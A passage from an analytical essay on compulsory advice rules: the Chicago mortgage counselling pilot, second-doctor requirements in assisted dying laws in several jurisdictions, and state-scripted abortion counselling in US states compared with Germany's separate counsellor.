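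Lenders feared that the database would lead to lawsuits or the loss of their licences. Yet the counselling agencies knew of no case in which the regulator had investigated a loan they had marked as possibly fraudulent. Fear of review was apparently enough to influence lenders for 20 weeks, but it might have worn off over the planned four years, once they noticed that nothing happened to them.

### Borrowers who ignored a warning

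One counselling agency gave the economists its records of 191 sessions, which give more direct evidence of how borrowers responded. About 19% of the borrowers dropped the offer, and those whose counsellor had called it unaffordable or fraudulent were more likely to do so. Another 40% or so changed some of the terms, but borrowers whose loans had "no issues" did this about as often as those who had received a warning. Counsellors commonly recommended fixed rates, yet as many borrowers switched from a fixed rate to an adjustable one as the other way round. About half of the problem loans that went ahead were unchanged.

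The economists tracked 121 of the loans that went ahead. Borrowers who had received a warning defaulted within 18 months 6.5 percentage points more often than those who had not, and the gap was 12.3 points for warnings of suspected fraud. Neither difference is statistically significant, since only about 16 of the 121 borrowers had defaulted by then. If the first figure is about right, the counsellors could identify worse loans, but most borrowers who ignored their warnings had not defaulted after 18 months.

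A lender's computer might have picked out the same loans that counsellors warned about. The economists matched the counselled loans with 1,048 similar ones in zip codes outside the pilot. Loans that resembled the ones with warnings also defaulted about 6 percentage points more often, although no counsellor had seen them. Warnings about affordability and interest rates therefore seem to have added little to what was already in the file. Fraud may be different, because a counsellor who talks to the borrower can discover that the income on the form is invented, but the sample is too small to be sure.

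This agency may not have been typical either. It found no issues with 101 of the 155 loans that went ahead (65%), compared with 12% of all reviews in the pilot. Borrowers dropped some of the worst loans, but far too few to explain the gap. Either this agency saw much better loans than the others or its counsellors were much easier to satisfy.

### Lost credit, protests and the early end

The pilot also harmed some people by preventing them from getting a mortgage. The 2013 paper estimates that 32% of the low-score loans the pilot prevented would have defaulted within 18 months. Some of the other borrowers were still better off without the loan, since about half of the comparison loans had defaulted within three years, but others lost the chance to buy or refinance a home with a loan they could have afforded.

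In their 2009 paper the economists sketched a cost-benefit calculation and then warned against trusting it. Five fewer defaults per hundred low-score borrowers, at a loss of about $57,000 per foreclosure, would save $2,850 per borrower, compared with a $300 fee. By the break-even formula, counselling easily pays for itself. But the calculation counts only people who got a mortgage, so it omits the main cost, and it also omits the benefit to neighbours of fewer empty houses.

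Housing Action Illinois denied that there was conclusive evidence of lost credit. It pointed out that more than 300 licensed businesses had arranged loans in the area during the pilot, but many of these were brokers, who can all sell loans from the same few lenders. It also said that mortgage lending is always slow between Thanksgiving and New Year, but the season was just as slow in the similar zip codes, where lending fell much less.

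The choice of area caused even more anger than the loss of lending. About 81% of its residents were Black or Hispanic, and critics called the requirement redlining, which means denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. A pastor quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *Borrowing Trouble* called the requirement "the most racist piece of legislation" of its kind. An immigrants' rights activist said undocumented Hispanic residents were afraid to buy homes because the database might reveal their status. According to the ABA Journal's *Mortgage Counseling Hits Roadblocks*, homeowner Tammy Peña sued after a potential buyer backed out rather than go to counselling.

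Mortgage brokers and estate agents, who were losing business, joined community groups in opposing the pilot. The alliance doesn't discredit the residents' complaint. Legislators meant to protect neighbourhoods with many foreclosures, but a careful borrower with a poor credit score had to see a counsellor on one side of a zip code boundary but not the other.

Inman's *Governor suspends Chicago anti-predatory lending program* (2007) reported a study that found home sales in the area had fallen by nearly half. University of Illinois researchers put the fall at 30% relative to comparable areas, the more useful figure because sales were also weakening elsewhere. House prices, which residents had also worried about, did not change measurably. The legislators who had sponsored the pilot insisted it was working, but Governor Rod Blagojevich ordered its suspension on 19 January 2007 (Lincoln Daily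 News, *Gov. Blagojevich orders immediate suspension of HB 4050 predatory lending pilot program*, 2007). Lenders that had left soon came back.

Much of the disruption was probably avoidable. Under the pilot, a lender could lose its right to foreclose over a clerical error, even if it had tried in good faith to comply. The economists think that protection for honest mistakes would have persuaded more lenders to stay. The pilot also covered a small area, so lenders could easily leave, and some may have done so partly to make the pilot look bad. Leaving would have been much harder under a statewide rule.

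The state tried again with a programme for all of Cook County, which includes Chicago and many of its suburbs. The Illinois governor's office promised in *Governor Blagojevich announces new rules to help protect homebuyers in Cook County* (2007) that the state would focus on lenders and their loans instead of borrowers' credit histories. That dealt with the complaint about singling out neighbourhoods, but the new programme needed more counsellors. Housing Action Illinois estimated that the agencies would have to hire at least 25, and the northern suburbs had two. The Illinois General Assembly also amended the law so that brokers could not sue counsellors for damages over advice given in good faith, a protection counsellors needed because they reported on brokers to the state regulator.

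### Other compulsory counselling

American law also requires counselling before an older homeowner takes out a federally insured reverse mortgage, a loan against the home that must be repaid when the borrower dies or moves out. With few exceptions, people must get credit counselling before they file for personal bankruptcy. Both rules apply nationwide, so researchers can't compare neighbourhoods covered by the rule with exempt ones, as they could in Chicago.

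The Chicago results give some reason to expect less from the bankruptcy counselling rule. Before a bankruptcy filing, there is no new loan offer for the counsellor to review and no lender who might become more careful as a result, so the session can help only by informing or advising the client. The client may also have few alternatives left, like a borrower a few days from closing. A reverse mortgage counsellor can at least examine the lender's offer, but this will worry lenders only if somebody acts on what the counsellor reports.

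The Chicago findings don't show that financial education is useless, as the economists who reported them acknowledge. In 2010 they also published an evaluation of a long-term voluntary programme for people hoping to buy a home. Someone with months to prepare can repair their credit or choose a cheaper house, which a borrower with a signing date can't do. But voluntary programmes tend to attract cautious people, so good results would be weak evidence about the effects of compelling everyone else to take part. Evidence on compulsory lessons is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues note that one study of financial education requirements in American high schools found that former pupils built up more assets later in life, while another, with more data, found no effect on whether they invested.

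The economists' most practical suggestion is to hold compulsory sessions before anyone schedules the closing. In 2009 they also proposed requiring lenders to refund the application fee to borrowers who change their minds after counselling. Either change would make the advice easier to act on without requiring better counsellors.

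## The second doctor in assisted dying laws

In the Australian state of Victoria, a terminally ill adult can ask for a doctor's help to die, but two doctors must separately find the person eligible. The patient can't overrule the second doctor, whose job is therefore to approve the request, not just to inform the patient or make a recommendation. By contrast, a borrower in Chicago could sign the loan whatever the counsellor reported, and a wife can sign a guarantee that her solicitor thinks is foolish.

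The interested party is also harder to identify. The first doctor has little to gain, since the work is badly paid and time-consuming, according to the Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025), the official body that examines every Victorian case. A relative might gain by inheriting or by no longer having to provide care, but often there is no such relative. The second doctor checks whether the first got the medical facts right and whether the patient is choosing freely. In *Etridge* the House of Lords thought it unreasonable to make solicitors confirm that a wife was free of undue influence, but assisted dying laws require doctors to do something very similar.

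### Four versions of the rule

A patient in Victoria first makes a request to a doctor who has taken the state's training course. This doctor checks that the patient is an adult, is a citizen or permanent resident, and has lived in Victoria for at least a year. The patient must be able to make the decision, and must have an advanced disease that causes unacceptable suffering and will probably cause death within six months (12 months for a neurodegenerative disease). If the first doctor finds the patient eligible, a second trained doctor assesses the same criteria. Either doctor must consult a specialist if they can't decide whether the patient is able to make the decision or whether the disease qualifies.

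The patient then makes a written declaration and a final request, normally at least nine days after the first. After that, the health department has three business days to decide whether to issue a permit for the drug.

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, the Dutch euthanasia statute of 2002 and Canada's Criminal Code also require a second assessor, on different terms.

| | Oregon | Netherlands | Canada | Victoria |
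|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the second assessor | The first doctor | The first doctor, usually through an on-call rota | The first assessor or a local co-ordination service | The first doctor, sometimes with a state service's help |
| Ties that disqualify | None listed | Any that compromise independence from the doctor or patient | Supervising or mentoring the other assessor, expecting to gain from the death, or any other tie that would affect objectivity | Must be independent of the first doctor |
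| Training | No special course, but must be qualified to judge the disease | No legal requirement, but doctors on the rota have it | No compulsory national course | Compulsory state course |
| If the second assessor disagrees | The patient can try another doctor | The first doctor may go ahead, but must justify it | The patient can try another assessor | The first doctor can refer the patient to another second assessor |

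The Netherlands is the exception to the rule that the second doctor must agree. The law requires the first doctor to consult an independent colleague, who sees the patient and writes an opinion, but the opinion isn't binding. In practice it is very influential. The regional committees that review every Dutch case after the death, known as the RTE, write in their report for 2025 that patients must convince both doctors that their suffering has no prospect of improving.

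Canada's list of forbidden ties comes closest to the tests of independence that the Maryland cases suggested. In Oregon, a partner in the same practice could confirm the first doctor's opinion. None of the four laws forbids the two assessors from discussing the patient or requires the second to form an opinion without knowing the first's. In Victoria, the second doctor always knows the first's opinion, because patients reach the second assessment only if the first doctor has found them eligible.

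None of the four laws makes a single refusal final either. This helps people whom a doctor has wrongly refused, but it also weakens the check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second assessor wrongly approves 10% of ineligible patients and wrongly refuses 10% of eligible ones. If patients can see three assessors in turn, and the assessors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one approves an ineligible patient is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, while all three would refuse only one in a thousand eligible patients. Whether to allow repeat attempts therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and people who disagree about assisted dying tend to disagree about that too.

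A wrong refusal can do harm. The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board mentions a coroner's finding about several people who took their own lives after a doctor found them ineligible, or because they believed a doctor would.

### The Dutch service of trained consultants

A doctor who has to find a second assessor might choose a friend. To reduce this risk, the Netherlands has a service called SCEN (Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands), which grew out of a project in Amsterdam in the late 1990s. The Royal Dutch Medical Association runs it and trains the doctors who take part. They work on regional rotas, so a doctor who needs a consultant normally gets whoever is on duty.

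The SCEN doctor reads the patient's file, talks to the first doctor and visits the patient, then writes a report assessing the request against the legal criteria. These include whether the request is voluntary and well considered and whether the suffering is unbearable. The SCEN doctor can also conclude that the patient doesn't meet the criteria yet, and come back if the illness gets worse. SCEN doctors also give informal support to colleagues, many of whom rarely handle such requests.

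A rota like this would have suited Maryland. It also gives the first doctor a consultant who is familiar with the law, while a doctor chosen only for expertise in the patient's disease may not be.

A Dutch doctor who goes ahead against the consultant's opinion has to explain the decision to the review committee, which also has the consultant's report. If the committee decides that the doctor did not act with due care, it informs the prosecutors and the health inspectorate. Most doctors would presumably rather wait or ask for another opinion than take that risk, so a non-binding opinion may stop nearly as many cases as a binding one.

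The Dutch review committees rarely find fault. In 2025, 10,341 people died by euthanasia in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026). The committees judged seven cases careless in 2025 and six in 2024, according to a ministerial letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of the Dutch parliament. Some of the faults they find concern consultation. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Annual report 2022* lists six of that year's 13 careless cases under the heading of consulting an independent physician.

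These figures measure how often the committees criticise a doctor after a death. They leave out every case where the consultant objected and the first doctor stopped, so they don't measure how often the two doctors disagree.

Dutch patients can also look for a different first doctor. The Euthanasia Expertise Centre takes on patients whose own doctors won't help them, and its doctors reported 1,460 cases in 2025, about one in seven of the national total. They handled 96 of the 174 cases based on psychiatric illness. So a first refusal is often not final, although many of the first doctors probably refused because they object to euthanasia or found the case too difficult, rather than because they judged the patient ineligible.

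### How often the second doctor disagrees in Victoria

Victoria publishes a count for each stage. In the year to June 2025, second doctors found the patient ineligible in 6 of 688 assessments, or about 0.9%. Since the law took effect in June 2019, they have done so in 25 of 3,079, or 0.8%. In Michigan, by comparison, second surgeons did not confirm 10.6% of proposed operations.

| Year to June | First doctor: ineligible | Second doctor: ineligible | Department: permit refused |
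|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 of 353 | 2 of 299 | 41 of 278 |
| 2021 | 22 of 487 | 6 of 404 | 36 of 402 |
| 2022 | 33 of 585 | 5 of 491 | 16 of 455 |
| 2023 | 11 of 612 | 5 of 533 | 0 of 485 |
| 2024 | 4 of 732 | 1 of 664 | 0 of 597 |
| 2025 | 8 of 799 | 6 of 688 | 0 of 634 |

The true number of refusals is probably higher. The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board warns that doctors don't always submit a form when they find someone ineligible. A doctor who can see that a patient has years to live may tell the patient so without submitting one.

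The table also counts forms rather than people. If one doctor refuses a patient and another then approves, the table records an unconnected refusal and approval, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 25 refusals another doctor later reversed. Oregon's figures are even less useful here because doctors there only have to report on patients who receive a prescription.

Victoria's totals also don't show which criterion the second doctor thought the patient failed. Specialist referrals give an indirect clue about capacity. Since 2019, doctors have referred only 35 applicants because they were unsure whether the person could make the decision, and none in the latest year. Either capacity is rarely in doubt among these applicants, or doctors seldom assess it closely enough to become unsure.

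The assessments don't seem to change many patients' minds. Of the 1,300 applications withdrawn since 2019, 1,039 were for applicants who had died, and doctors recorded only 14 as cases where the applicant had decided not to proceed.

### Do first doctors screen well, or do second doctors defer?

A disagreement rate below 1% has two obvious explanations. The first doctor may already be turning away nearly everyone who doesn't qualify, so the second sees few ineligible patients. Or the second doctor may be going along with whatever the first decided.

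The refusal rate alone can't show whether the second doctor is an effective check. Leaving aside wrong refusals, it is the share of referred patients who are really ineligible (*u*) multiplied by the share of those whom the second doctor catches (*d*). If 1% are ineligible and the second doctor catches 80% of them, the system is working very well and the refusal rate is 0.8%. The rate is also 0.8% if 10% are ineligible and the second doctor catches only 8% of them, which is hardly a check at all.

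A fair amount of evidence supports the kinder explanation. Age, citizenship and residence can be checked against records. In 2024–25, 82% of applicants had cancer and about three-quarters were already receiving palliative care, so most had a diagnosis that several other doctors had looked at. An independent review of Victoria's law found no reports of ineligible people gaining access, according to *Victoria accepts voluntary assisted dying recommendations* (2025). That is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. If both doctors had missed pressure from a relative, it isn't clear who would have reported it, since the patient would be dead and the relative would keep quiet.

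However, the second doctor knows from the start that a colleague has found the patient eligible, and that a refusal will be a serious blow to someone who is dying. The trend over time also casts slight doubt on the more charitable explanation. First doctors found 5.6% of applicants ineligible in 2021–22 and only 0.5% two years later. If only first doctors had become more lenient, second doctors using their own judgement should have found more people ineligible, but they found fewer. Doctors may have got better at spotting ineligible patients before starting the paperwork, and the missing forms make this plausible. But the same figures would appear if both doctors had become more lenient.

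Screening probably explains most of the agreement, because many of the criteria are easy to check. For the harder judgements, about pressure, capacity and how long someone has left, the published figures fit either explanation.

Some better data should be easy to get. The state's online system already identifies who made each assessment, so officials could check whether doctors who often work together disagree less than doctors paired for the first time. They could also publish the criterion behind each refusal and follow refused patients to see whether another doctor approved them. In a more demanding test, second doctors would assess a mix of patients whom first doctors had accepted and refused, without being told which were which. A second doctor who had been deferring to first doctors would then find noticeably more people ineligible than before.

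Researchers can test the prognoses separately by using the dates of death of the people who received a permit but died without taking the drug, about 32% of the total. These dates would show how often two doctors agreed that a patient had six months to live when the patient lived much longer, although people who never take the drug may be sicker than those who do.

### A small group of doctors

Deference seems more plausible when the same few doctors keep checking each other's work. In 2024–25, Victoria had 423 doctors registered for assisted dying, of whom 228 made at least one assessment. Thirty-two of them made half of all first and second assessments, and the ten busiest made 26%, averaging 39 each.

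In a debate recorded by the Parliament of Victoria (2025), a member said that ten doctors had managed more than half of all cases the year before. This figure is closer to 26% than it looks, because every completed case needs two doctors. Ten doctors who make about a quarter of the assessments can therefore be involved in up to about half of the cases.

Concentration has some benefit, since a doctor who has made 39 assessments in a year has probably seen more doubtful cases than the 27% of active doctors who made only one. But it also means that the second opinion comes from someone with a similar outlook, who may soon want the same favour from the first doctor. Doctors who object to assisted dying don't take the training, so everyone in the pool is at least willing to approve a request. The same must be true in any country that lets doctors opt out.

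The shortage also means that some patients never get a second opinion. Victoria's navigator service, which helps people through the process, had 1,401 contacts in 2024–25, about 4% of them from people looking for a second trained doctor. Some first doctors in rural areas had to abandon a request because no second doctor could travel to the patient, and federal law prevents doctors from doing the assessment by video. In the same year, 171 applicants died before receiving a permit, most of them after only one or two assessments. Many had applied very late, so the second assessment was not the only reason they ran out of time, but it does lengthen the process.

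Assisted deaths in Victoria rose from 389 in 2024–25 to more than 500 the year after, according to The Catholic Herald's *Victoria reports death after partner took unused assisted dying drugs* (2026), which also reports that the state is preparing to widen eligibility and shorten the minimum wait. One reform that members of parliament discussed in 2025 would remove the third assessment that some people with neurodegenerative diseases currently need, a group that included 45 applicants in 2024–25. Removing it would free up specialists, but it would also leave only two doctors to judge the cases where the prognosis is longest.

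### Two doctors and a panel in England and Wales

The bill for England and Wales would have added a review panel as a further check. Nugent's *UK End of Life Bill* (2026), written in support of the bill, explains that two doctors would have assessed each request at least seven days apart. If both independently stated that the patient qualified, an Assisted Dying Review Panel would have considered the case and could have issued a certificate. A reflection period, normally 14 days, would have followed. In the version that the House of Commons passed in 2025, the panel consisted of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. If the second doctor refused, that version let the patient see only one more doctor, which is stricter than the rules in Oregon or Canada.

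The 2025 bill passed the Commons by 23 votes, but opponents in the unelected House of Lords delayed it until it ran out of time. Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced a nearly identical bill on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). The Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Associated Press, 2026) called the result somewhat surprising, since MPs had backed assisted dying twice before. Assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales.

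Opponents argued, among other things, that the bill could not protect vulnerable people from coercion. Two doctors who may barely know the patient have to detect coercion that happens at home. A frightened patient may deny it, and one who has come to feel like a burden may sincerely say that the decision is their own. A third check may add little if it also relies on what the patient says.

Supporters answered that there are even fewer checks for coercion under existing law. Some people already travel to Switzerland to die, and Nugent's wife, who had cancer, prepared to take her own life if she needed to. No British doctor or panel has to ask such people beforehand whether anyone is pressuring them. Under the bill, at least two trained doctors would have asked this on different days, and the panel could have questioned both the patient and the doctors.

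Supporters compare the bill with what people already do without legal help, while opponents are concerned about people who would end their lives only if the law offered a way. The supporters are right that some scrutiny is better than none for the first group. For the second group, neither side has a good measure of how much coercion the assessors would miss. Lord Bingham expected a private meeting with a solicitor to deal with lies much better than with fear, and a doctor's assessment probably has the same weakness. A panel has one advantage over a third doctor, because a social worker may notice signs of control in a family that a cancer specialist would miss.

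The debate raised a separate problem with prognosis. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the Commons that when asked whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right." A second doctor can correct the first doctor's mistakes only if the two make different ones. Doctors who read the same scans and use the same survival statistics will tend to be wrong about the same patients, so their agreement is less informative than it seems. A panel would not fix this unless it brought in new medical information.

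### Jersey and the Isle of Man

Jersey and the Isle of Man, islands near Britain that make their own laws, have gone further than England. Jersey's assembly approved its law by 32 votes to 16 in February 2026 (Curphey, 2026, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*). The law received Royal Assent, the Crown's formal approval, in July (Bailey, 2026, *Jersey’s assisted dying law granted Royal Assent ahead of planned 2027 launch*). Jersey's government expects the service to open in late 2027. The Isle of Man's parliament passed its bill in March 2025, but the bill did not receive Royal Assent until 20 October 2026 (Curphey, *Isle of Man’s Assisted Dying Bill granted Royal Assent*).

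Both laws require two doctors, and on islands this small it may be hard to find a second who doesn't already know the first. Jersey has about a year left to decide where its second doctors will come from, and whether to record their reasons when they disagree.

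## Abortion counselling whose content the state writes

Many American states prescribe what a doctor must tell a patient before an abortion, whereas the second doctor in an assisted dying case chooses what to ask and what to conclude. Whoever writes the script can use the compulsory session to persuade, and some of these states want the patient to continue the pregnancy. In Maryland the buyer corrupted the advice, contrary to the law's purpose, but with scripted counselling the bias may come from the legislature that made the advice compulsory.

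It is also harder to say what good advice would achieve. The break-even formula for compulsory advice depends on how many people are about to make a serious mistake, and people who disagree about the moral status of the fetus will not agree on that number. But researchers can still check whether the information is accurate and whether it changes decisions.

### What patients in Michigan had to be told

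Judge Sima Patel set out Michigan's law in detail in the Michigan Court of Claims' *Northland Family Planning Center v Nessel*, the May 2025 ruling that struck most of it down. At least 24 hours before an abortion, the patient had to receive:

- the health department's summary of the procedure and its risks
- a picture and description of a fetus at about the same stage as hers
- a pamphlet on prenatal care and parenting
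- a summary about preventing coercion.

The summary of the procedure had to warn that some people feel depressed, guilty or angry afterwards, and to list services that help with raising a child or arranging an adoption. Patients could read all this on a state website and print a dated confirmation. The physician also had to explain in person the risks of the procedure and of continuing the pregnancy.

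Under this law the patient has no separate adviser. She hears the state's script from the clinic that will be paid to perform the abortion. Farr Curlin, a doctor who testified in defence of the law, said one reason for a script was that providers' biases and vested interest would influence whatever they told patients.

*Informed or Misinformed Consent* (Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 37 states had informed consent laws for abortion in 2013, and that 29 of these required material written by the state.

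### The test in Casey

The US Supreme Court at first rejected such laws. In 1983 it struck down an ordinance in Akron, Ohio, partly because the required information was meant to discourage abortion, and in 1986 it struck down a similar Pennsylvania law. It changed course in 1992, when it upheld a later Pennsylvania counselling law in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*.

*Casey* allowed a state to regulate abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb, as long as it did not impose an "undue burden", meaning a substantial obstacle to getting one. A state could require doctors to give patients information that was "truthful and not misleading". This could include information about the fetus as well as the patient's health, which the lead opinion compared to telling someone who needs a kidney about the risks to the donor. The state could hope that the information would persuade the patient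 to choose childbirth, but its methods had to be "calculated to inform the woman's free choice, not hinder it".

The Pennsylvania law was milder than Michigan's. The patient had to be told that a state booklet existed, but she could decline to read it. A doctor could also leave out information that he reasonably believed would seriously harm her health.

The test rules out false statements more easily than slanted ones. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a South Dakota law that made doctors tell patients about an "increased risk" of suicide after an abortion. Daniels and colleagues explain that the court accepted a statistical association without proof that abortion causes suicide. Most patients would probably take the warning to mean that abortion causes the increase. Michigan's warning about guilt and depression raises the same problem. It is true, but it can mislead patients if they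 conclude that abortion is unusually likely to cause these feelings. Charise Loder, a doctor who testified against the law, said she tells her patients that they may feel sadness or guilt after an abortion, but she tells patients the same after a miscarriage.

### State courts after Dobbs

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. The ruling effectively overturned *Casey*, according to FindLaw, so a patient can no longer rely on *Casey* to challenge a misleading script. Some states, including Texas and Alabama, then banned nearly all abortions. Where abortion is still legal, most limits on what a state can make doctors say now come from state constitutions. Judges in three states struck down counselling or waiting rules in 2026.

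Michigan's voters added a right to reproductive freedom to their constitution in November 2022. The state can now restrict abortion before viability only to protect the patient's health, by the least restrictive means, in line with evidence-based medicine and without infringing on her own decision-making. Legislators repealed several restrictions in 2023 but fell one vote short of repealing the counselling law and the 24-hour wait, according to *Eliminating Remaining Barriers to Abortion Access in Michigan*, a timeline from the Center for Reproductive Rights, whose lawyers then challenged both. The attorney general agreed with the challengers, so a separate team from her office defended the law.

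This test is much stricter than the one in *Casey*, because encouraging childbirth is no longer a permitted aim. An accurate picture of a fetus can fail it. Patel found that the state was "metaphorically putting its finger on the scale". In November 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals also ruled unanimously against the wait and the consent forms (McNamara 2026, *Appeals court finds Michigan abortion restrictions unconstitutional under voter-approved amendment*). *Michigan Court Strikes Down Pro-Life Laws Under Radical Abortion Amendment* (Ertelt 2026), written for an anti-abortion news site, describes the same provisions as protecting women and unborn children.

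Patel kept one requirement, that clinics ask each patient whether anyone is pressuring her to have an abortion. This requirement is the closest to the old law of undue influence, and the state has much less room to argue for an answer in a question than in a pamphlet.

In August 2026, Kansas judge Christopher Jayaram permanently blocked a 24-hour wait and a list of required disclosures, including that it "may be possible" to reverse a medication abortion. He called this theory "untested and experimental" (Eyermann 2026, *Johnson County judge strikes down Kansas abortion restrictions*). On that finding, the statement might have failed even *Casey*'s test. The state's lawyers have since tried to reopen the case by accusing the judge of religious discrimination (Kaminski 2026, *Lawyers try to revive Kansas anti-abortion laws*). In June, a Wyoming judge struck down a 48-hour wait because the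 state had not shown a compelling interest in it (Law360, *Wyo. Judge Nixes 3 Abortion Care Limits As Unconstitutional*). The ruling also ended an ultrasound requirement (Wolfson 2026, *Wyoming judge strikes down ultrasound requirement, two other abortion laws*).

### How accurate the booklets were

Judges who applied *Casey* mostly assumed that the states' information was correct. Daniels and her colleagues tested that assumption for one subject, embryonic and fetal development, which took up most of the booklets.

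The researchers collected the material that 23 states had published by spring 2013 and reduced it to 896 separate statements, without pictures or state names. Three specialists in anatomy rated the statements about early pregnancy and four others rated those about late pregnancy, without being told that the project was about abortion. They rated each statement on two scales, one from completely true (1) to completely false (5) and the other from not misleading to misleading. The researchers counted a statement as inaccurate if its average rating was 3 or more.

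By this measure, 31% of the statements were inaccurate. The share was 45% for statements about the first trimester, 29% for the second and 13% for the third. More than 90% of American abortions take place in the first trimester. One booklet dated the head's formation to week 2, which is roughly when conception happens if weeks are counted from the last menstrual period, as doctors usually do.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Only three raters assessed the statements about early pregnancy, so one person's opinion could decide whether a statement passed. The raters answered "unsure" 29% of the time, and the researchers dropped those answers, which left some statements with even fewer ratings. The raters may also have been confused about dates, because the researchers arranged the statements by weeks since the last period but wrote instructions that referred to weeks since fertilisation,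 which happens about two weeks later. That difference matters most in early pregnancy, where most of the errors were. The ranking of states is also uncertain, because the article's text puts Michigan last, with 47% of its statements inaccurate, while the table gives Michigan 44% and puts North Carolina last.

Still, the errors tended to make the fetus seem larger or more developed than it was, which careless writing alone would not explain. Confusion over dates might explain some of that pattern, but not the statement that a fetus can cry at 16 weeks, which the raters scored as completely false. Daniels and her colleagues also rejected the explanation that the science was unsettled, since standard textbooks agree on most of these stages of development.

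The study did not cover pictures or medical risks, and witnesses in Michigan disagreed about both. Loder said the state's fetal images were not to scale and made pregnancies look further along than they were. Curlin called the materials even-handed and the fetal chart "reasonably accurate", though he admitted the chart was outside his expertise.

The two sides also disputed the evidence on mental health. The challengers' witnesses relied on the Turnaway Study, which compared women who had abortions with women whom clinics turned away for being just past the time limit. It found that those turned away had more anxiety and stress at first, but that the two groups had similar mental health in the long run. Monique Wubbenhurst, a doctor who defended the law, objected that only 19% of the original patients took part for the full five years, and that those with the worst experiences might have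 been the most likely to drop out. That is a reasonable concern about the long-term results, but it doesn't show that the warnings were right.

### Words, waiting and travel

Counselling in Chicago seems to have worked mainly because lenders knew that an outsider would review their loans. A script read to a patient has no such effect, so it can change decisions only through what it tells her or the trouble of receiving it. Most states combined the script with a waiting period and often a second trip, so their effects are hard to separate.

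Wisconsin already required counselling and a 24-hour wait before an abortion. In July 2013, it began to require clinics to place the ultrasound image in the patient's line of sight and describe it to her, though she could look away. In *Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law*, Upadhyay, Kimport and colleagues (2017) examined 5,342 patient charts from a Milwaukee clinic, covering the year before the change and the year after. Because the wait was the same in both years, a difference between them could reflect what patients saw and heard.

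The share of eligible patients who did not have an abortion at the clinic rose from 8.7% to 11.2%, or about one extra patient in 40. The researchers counted all of these patients as continuing their pregnancies, although some may have gone to another clinic. The increase was still statistically significant after adjustment for other differences, but barely. A second method, which checked for a break in the monthly trend, found no significant effect, though it may have been too weak to detect one this small. More patients also had to pay the full cost themselves in the second year, and paying the full cost was linked much more strongly than the law was with not having the abortion.

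The researchers also interviewed 23 patients. Nineteen had looked at the image, and most said it made no difference to their decision. Two, both unsure beforehand, said it helped them decide to continue the pregnancy. So required information probably changes a few decisions, mainly among undecided people. Curlin saw such changes of mind as proof that the information helps, but they could equally show that it pressures people, because counting changed decisions doesn't distinguish help from pressure.

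*Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* reports interviews from Utah, which required a 72-hour wait. Women commonly learned of the wait only when they called a clinic. Some looked for an appointment in another state to avoid it but ended up waiting in Utah. One woman who had been raped learned that the clinic's next free appointments were weeks away, longer than the legal wait, and went to Nevada instead. Another drove five hours to Salt Lake City, although there was a clinic two hours away in Idaho, because Utah let her attend the information session by video and Idaho would have required more visits. The interviews show how delay and travel burden women, but not how many continue a pregnancy as a result.

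A second trip is a burden regardless of what the script contains. Loder said that patients who had to come twice needed transport, childcare and time off work for both visits. A legislature that only wants patients to be informed could let them receive the information by telephone or online and would lose little. But online delivery can also cause delays. In Michigan, some patients had to postpone the procedure because they had no printer for the website's confirmation page.

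### Informed choice or a captive audience

Defenders of scripts point out that an abortion can't be undone. If a state can require advice before someone gives up a pension, they argue, it can make sure that a patient knows what an abortion involves and what help she could get if she had the child. They also argue that leaving the content to doctors isn't neutral. Wubbenhurst thought it paternalistic for a doctor to decide which facts a patient would find relevant, and Curlin said that doctors in every field hand out standard leaflets, which patients can skim. Defenders add that a script guarantees some basic information to patients whose doctors are in a hurry, and that an elected government may say that unborn life has value as long as the patient makes the final decision.

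Critics reply that a citizen can ignore a government advertisement, but a patient must sit through the state's message before she can have the abortion. She hears it from a doctor or nurse, whom she expects to act in her interest, so she may not realise that some of it is meant to change her mind. The doctor can explain which parts the state wrote and which are wrong, but Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a bioethicist who testified against the Michigan law, said that doing so amounts to a bait and switch and makes patients trust their doctors less. The same text also goes to everyone, so patients who were ending a wanted pregnancy because the fetus could not survive still received the parenting pamphlet.

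Michigan publishes a consent form for genetic testing that doctors don't have to use, but those who do are presumed to have informed the patient properly. A similar rule for abortion would set a minimum without forcing doctors to say things they believe are false, though it would not satisfy legislators who want every patient to hear the state's view.

Defenders of state-written counselling are right that the clinic has a financial interest in the patient's decision, as a pension adviser does under contingent charging. But this supports requiring a separate adviser more than it supports a script, because a clinic that can't be trusted to inform patients fairly can also hurry through the state's text.

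### Germany's separate counsellor

Germany requires a separate adviser. Abortion on request is unlawful there but goes unpunished in the first 12 weeks after conception if the woman has had counselling at a recognised centre at least three days earlier. She takes the centre's certificate to the doctor. The arrangement goes back to a 1993 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state must protect unborn life but may do so in early pregnancy through counselling instead of punishment.

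| | Pennsylvania law upheld in *Casey* | Michigan's former law | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counsels | The clinic | The clinic | A separate recognised centre |
| Who decides the content | The state | The state | The counsellor, within aims set by law |
| What the woman can decline | The state booklet | Almost nothing | Giving her reasons |
| Minimum wait | 24 hours | 24 hours | Three days |

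German law gives the counsellor two aims that can conflict. Under section 219 of the Criminal Code, counselling serves to protect unborn life and should encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy. The Pregnancy Conflict Act requires the counsellor to leave the outcome open and not to lecture or patronise her. The usual reading is that the counsellor may offer encouragement and practical help, such as advice on benefits and housing, but must accept whatever the woman decides. This leaves individual counsellors a lot of discretion. They can ask for the woman's reasons but can't force her to give them, and they can't delay the certificate until the 12-week limit has passed.

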